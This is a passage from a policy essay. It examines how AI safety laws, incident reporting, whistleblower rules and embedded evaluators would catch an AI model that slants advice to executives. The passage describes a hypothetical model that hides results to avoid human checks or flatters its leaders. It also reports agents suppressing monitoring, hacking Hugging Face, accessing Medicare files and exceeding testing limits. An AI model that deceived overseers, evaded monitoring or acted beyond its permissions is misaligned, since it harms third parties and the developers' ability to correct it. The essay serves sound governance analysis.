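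### The published framework and the private summaries

Every large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The company must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

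In the invented case, the public could read about the company's procedures but would learn nothing about the training plan. The framework could still help indirectly, because breaking it violates the law. Suppose the company had promised that a person would check the raw results behind any AI analysis used to choose a training method. An employee who knew that nobody had checked them could report a definite breach without proving that a catastrophe was likely. However, the penalty of up to $1 million per violation gives companies a reason to avoid such specific promises.

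The law also requires a company to publish a transparency report for each new model, but only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses a similar definition to avoid telling Britain's AI Security Institute about Agent-2. A company that kept a model for internal use would not have to publish a transparency report, although Anthropic has described some of its internal models in voluntary risk reports.

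The provision most relevant to the executives' decision requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

The office would hear about the plan only if the company had assessed it for catastrophic risk and thought it worth including in the summary. Even then, the officials would be further from the evidence than the executives, because they would read only a summary of an assessment that might be based on the same misleading analysis, and would not see the pilot results. If the executives adopted the plan the day after sending a summary, the next summary might arrive three months later, when much of the training was over.

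The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If executives believed the model, their statements would meet the good-faith condition. Whether the statements were reasonable might depend on whether the executives could reasonably rely on the model's analysis without looking at the pilot results.

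### Reporting an incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

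Most of the listed incidents require actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer. The table applies that provision to two explanations for the misleading analysis.

| What the provision requires | The model hid the problem to avoid human checks | The model told the executives what they wanted to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Yes | Arguable |
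| An attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably, since the plan removes human graders | Probably not |
| Behaviour outside a test designed to provoke it | Yes | Yes |
| A demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The executives would have read the same memo in both cases, so they might be unable to tell whether they had to report a problem. The 15-day reporting period begins only when someone discovers the problem.

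Direct interference with monitoring is easier to classify than a memo that gives too little weight to an objection, because engineers can test whether an alert still works and there is no comparable test for the memo. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint in a lawsuit against the company, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

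### Employees who speak up

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company can't retaliate or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

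The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the disclosure law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The head of safety is probably a covered employee, but the chief financial officer probably isn't. An engineer who ran the grading pilot may not be covered either, although she has the best evidence that the analysis is wrong. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a legal violation, but it may not help if the plan is dangerous but legal.

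Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. One removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Contractors often do the grading work that could reveal the problem in this case. The AI-specific provisions also don't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so they wouldn't have covered Jenny, the junior employee in Anthropic's simulation, if she had gone to either.

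Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The person who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. These quarterly disclosures could have helped with the problem OpenAI's former directors described, because the board would not have depended entirely on the chief executive to hear about safety concerns.

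In the invented case, though, some of the eight executives would probably receive the complaint about their own decision. The law withholds a report from any officer accused in it of wrongdoing, but executives who believed a misleading analysis may only have made a mistake, so this exception might not apply to them. Any director outside the circle would at least learn that somebody objected.

These protections make it safer to speak up, but they don't help anyone notice a problem. If each person has a 2% chance of noticing, as in the toy calculation, there is a 15% chance that at least one of eight people notices. If only half of those who notice would speak up, the chance that anyone speaks up is 8%, and perfect protection would raise it only to 15%. In a circle of 40, the same protection would raise the chance from 33% to 55%.

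### What stays confidential

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know the information", the same rule that a secretive company applies to its employees. Internal-use summaries, incident reports and covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The attorney general must do the same for covered employees' reports. The law doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use summaries. The law expressly allows officials to pass individual incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

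An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose risk assessments of their internal models to the public. According to the September 2025 committee analysis, lawmakers removed that requirement as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those grounds for redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years, which a later investigator could check.

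The protection could be weakest in a secret government project. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A defence contract like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* might therefore override some of the duties to inform California.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will apply from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it requires large developers to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another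 reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IRMI notes that incident reports must state whether internal use was involved.

New York gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident instead of 15 days. It also has higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither difference would help much with the executives' plan, which the company doesn't know it should report.

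Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. California considered requiring annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers later dropped them. An auditor with access to internal records might find the grading pilot, which an official could not do by reading a summary. But an auditor who checks only whether the executives held the required review could pass a company whose review relied entirely on the misleading analysis.

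Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the Act requires disclosures to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish similar information. Companies can give regulators details that they would never publish, but outside researchers can't check those details. European rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

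### How late notice can come

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July and announced this the next day.

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack, but California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his broader original bill.

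Notice took much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the event. California's lawsuit also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites that month, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

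OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, depending on which day in August it did so, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days after that. A rule requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, so the government would still have waited at least 46 days.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has disclosed such events months later. In October, it revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department said that it processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised.

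The public may also hear about only some incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit rests on state laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general can therefore act on conduct that SB 53 doesn't require a company to report, but only after learning about it.

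A misleading analysis would probably take longer to discover than any of these events. An intrusion can leave login records and copied files, and its victim has a reason to investigate. A misleading analysis looks like any other document, and executives may sincerely defend the resulting decision as their own. Even if the company saves every conversation with the model, it can't search for misleading emphasis as it would for an unauthorised login. To find it, someone has to compare the analysis with the results it left out or explained away.

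### Proposed changes to California's law

In response to the incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend ways to widen the range of reportable incidents, including losses of control like the recent hacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal concerned conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so it wouldn't cover an AI's advice to OpenAI's own leaders.

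Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These were still proposals, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

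Protecting contractors would help most with the executives' plan, because a contract grader who saw the pilot results could report them more safely. Officials could tell from the computing power figure how heavily the company relied on AI for research, but not that eight people had just relied on it for a decision. The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testers who started early enough might find the grading error.

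At the federal level, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put an official in charge of designing the process. That month, three federal agencies also published incident-response practices, which Hoefer describes as voluntary.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Reporting takes staff time, especially if every state sets its own deadlines and forms. But lawmakers had already raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so smaller companies avoid most of the duties. California and New York can also accept incident reporting under an equivalent or stricter federal standard, which would reduce duplication. The maximum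 penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold, which may be too small to deter it from hiding a problem.

Lower thresholds for reporting incidents would create more work. Judging by OpenAI's reported total, one company could send the state dozens of reports a year. A 48-hour deadline might also lead companies to file reports before anyone understood what had happened, though SB 53 already lets them amend a report later. A company might look less carefully for problems if its findings could end up in a lawsuit. GovAI recommends reporting near misses and testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.

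Trade secrets make it harder for a company to disclose an AI's advice than its intrusions. A company can report that an agent broke into a website without revealing how it trains its models. But to judge the executives' decision, an official would need the training plan and the pilot results, which would be valuable to rivals. A summary vague enough to protect that information may also leave out what the official needs.

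As a compromise, the law could require companies to keep the evidence without sending it to the state. GovAI wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve for incident investigations. A similar rule could require a company to store the model's analysis, the results it was based on and the decision that followed. This wouldn't alert anyone to a problem, but an investigator who later became suspicious could compare these records.

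Security is a good reason not to publish everything. The California legislature found that publishing reports on incidents and internal use could threaten public safety. Even confidential reports carry some risk, since a state office that holds summaries from every large developer would attract spies. The risk grows with the detail the office collects, which is a reason to keep the raw results at the company and send a cleared official to read them there.

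## Outside evaluators and wider access to models

California's law doesn't let an official read raw results on a developer's premises, but two companies volunteered similar access in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These outside assessors would work inside the company and see its unreleased models and internal information. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment.

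Amodei mainly wanted a way to verify that companies were keeping their promises to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Catching slanted advice to executives is a different task, but the same access might help.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only group in the highest of three tiers of access. Groups in the lowest tier,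 such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and only in those. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR's team can therefore see much of what the models do, run its own tests, and reach both employees and the public. It is less clear how much the team will learn about decisions. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would be able to "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". That could let them ask why a launch went ahead.

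But evaluators with employee-like access can see only what an employee can, and a risk team presumably can't read the chief executive's conversations with Claude. METR's team also can't see material covered by lawyer-client privilege. If an executive asks the model about a launch that might lead to a lawsuit, the company might treat the conversation as privileged. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's plan included a desk and a badge for each evaluator, but an evaluator could have both and still be unable to read that conversation.

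Even a few outside evaluators can make a large company much more likely to notice a tilted decision if they don't share its employees' blind spots. In the toy calculation, 200 employees had a 69% chance of noticing one when there was a 30% chance that they all shared a blind spot. Adding six outside specialists, each with a 20% chance of noticing, raises the overall chance to only 70% if they have the same blind spot as the staff. If they don't, and they can see what the staff see, it rises to 92%.

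### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

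Apollo's agreement comes closest to covering an AI's advice. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A model that deliberately slanted a memo to weaken its own oversight would disprove that claim. However, the first stage gives Apollo selected models, training data, monitoring systems and behaviour that OpenAI has flagged. A memo that leaves out an awkward result probably wouldn't trigger a flag, and a model that flatters an executive may not be attempting subversion.

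The rules on talking to staff could matter more than the list of files. Apollo's team can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, but if one of them contacts the team first, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the leaders approved a training method after reading only the model's summary. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo had no independent evidence, Apollo couldn't publish the remark, though it could say that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

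Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose useful tips whatever the reason for the dismissals.

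### The White House accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee safety. These steps are voluntary, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

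A board committee would have the authority to question or stop a decision, which most evaluators lack. But its members could end up depending on the chief executive for their information, as OpenAI's former directors did. An auditor who reported directly to the committee could give it independent evidence to act on. The accord's wording permits this arrangement, but it also permits an auditor who checks paperwork once a year and reports to management.

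In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed including embedded evaluators in federal or other AI legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing. A legal requirement could at least stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

### Opening the model to thousands of researchers

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo proposes remedies for secrecy that involve far more people. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once its models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also publish its safety case, invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it on social media without having their posts vetted.

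He and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, had made related proposals in *Time* in 2024. They wanted developers to disclose major new capabilities when these first appear in testing, publish safety cases and the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues at Apollo recommended changes inside the company, including a team to manage internal use of its models and a board to oversee that use. They also wanted companies to share information about internal models with selected outsiders and to plan with governments for emergencies.

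The table compares these measures with what an observer needs.

| Measure | What it gives an observer | What the observer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published internal scores | Notice that a stronger model exists | The model's advice and the resulting decisions |
| Access for 10,000 researchers | Independent evidence about the model's habits | What it told a particular executive |
| Public safety cases that staff may criticise | Claims to check and a way to object | Decisions that the safety case doesn't cover |
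| Published goals and rules for the model | A standard for judging its behaviour | The behaviour itself |
| Whistleblower protection | A safer way to reach someone who can act | Any help in noticing a problem |
| An internal oversight board | Knowledge of some decisions and power over them | Evidence independent of the AI and management |

Wide access would be very good at exposing a common flaw. If a model left a bad result out of one summary in 1,000, and 10,000 researchers each requested ten summaries, they would receive about 100 faulty ones in total. Some researchers would probably notice. They could also test whether the model becomes more flattering when a user claims to be the chief executive.

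Tests by outside researchers wouldn't reveal what the model had told the real chief executive, who might have given it private files and months of earlier conversations. A scheming model could also behave well with strangers and save its slanted advice for people who control its training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the tests. Advice to executives is an unusual setting, and outside researchers would have to imitate it.

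Kokotajlo expects 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to go into studying the models and safety cases. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from a more representative range of people.

### Records of advice and opinions formed without it

More narrowly, the company could record what the AI tells leaders about major decisions and have a director or embedded evaluator compare those records with the evidence and the final choice, even when no one suspects a problem.

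The evaluator wouldn't have to check every decision. Say the company makes 20 decisions in a year, the model's slant affects all 20, and an evaluator with the raw results has a 50% chance of catching it in any decision she examines. If she examines five at random, she has a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if the slant affects only one of the 20, her chance falls to 12.5%, because she probably won't examine that decision. The company could therefore require a check before any decision that it can't easily reverse.

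GovAI's data-preservation proposal and the committee's shared AI logs in *AI 2027* are close to this idea, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced such a record for its own executives.

A company would have reasons to resist keeping a record of what its executives ask the model. Opponents in a lawsuit could demand the record, and executives might stop asking frank questions or ask them on a personal account. Limiting the record to a short list of decisions, such as launches, training methods and the model's own permissions, would make it less intrusive.

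The company could also ask a second group to reach its own recommendation before seeing the AI's. Three people might be enough, so the need for secrecy is a weak objection. The tie-break arrangement in *Beyond AI advice* is similar, and so are the competing papers that Kennedy's advisers wrote during the Cuban missile crisis. No AI developer seems to have publicly reported using a second group this way on a major decision.

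Leaders could use disagreements between the group and the model to decide what to investigate, though a disagreement wouldn't prove the model wrong. But the group needs evidence the model didn't produce. If AI systems ran the experiments and wrote the logs, three people might need weeks to repeat even the most important experiments. METR's team at Anthropic might be well suited to the task, since it has the expertise and can run its own tests.

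### When extra observers weaken the others

Adding observers can backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure. Guards may pay less attention because others are on duty, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and any new guard could be working with thieves.

At an AI company, an engineer who half suspects a summary might leave the matter to the evaluators. Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of adding them. If 40 employees each have a 2% chance of noticing a problem, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them will. Adding six evaluators with the same 2% chance raises the total to 61%, but if their arrival lowers each employee's chance to 1.7%, the total falls back to 55%. Six better evaluators, each with a 20% chance, would reach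 74% by themselves, even if every employee stopped looking. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid adding people in name only, but it does little to justify keeping out specialists with real access.

Directors may also be more reassured by the evaluators than they should be. A board could rely on evaluators who never saw the AI's advice, much as Michael Hayden relied on NSA lawyers who hadn't read the main legal opinions. Anthropic says embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability, but its directors could still trust a favourable report too much. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should make this mistake less likely.

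Evaluators who used the company's own model to sort through thousands of transcripts could also miss the same things as the executives.

### Theft

Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from being embedded at one lab while working at another. Supervision might protect secrets, but an engineer with doubts about a plan the chief executive favours would be less likely to share them with an evaluator while a company employee was watching.

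Anthropic's arrangement separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The observers are therefore also subject to need-to-know rules, and a team member who is unsure about a result can't show it to a METR colleague outside the team.

The fear of theft has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

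Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would make leaks much more likely. Even if each had only a 0.01% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. But they would use the model remotely without receiving its weights, and Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the model's capabilities anyway. A rival posing as a researcher to distill the model is a more serious worry, though monitoring the researchers' use would help.

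### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess for funding and, in some cases, other business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

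A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer still depends on that developer for access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, but Anthropic also chooses the evaluators.

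METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this pressure can work. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and Reuters reports that the evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that their judgment calls were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

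Their candour makes the report more trustworthy. Still, emphasis misled Truman about Hiroshima, and a reader who sees only the final version can't tell how much the emphasis changed. A board committee could ask the evaluators for the draft they wrote before the company commented on it.
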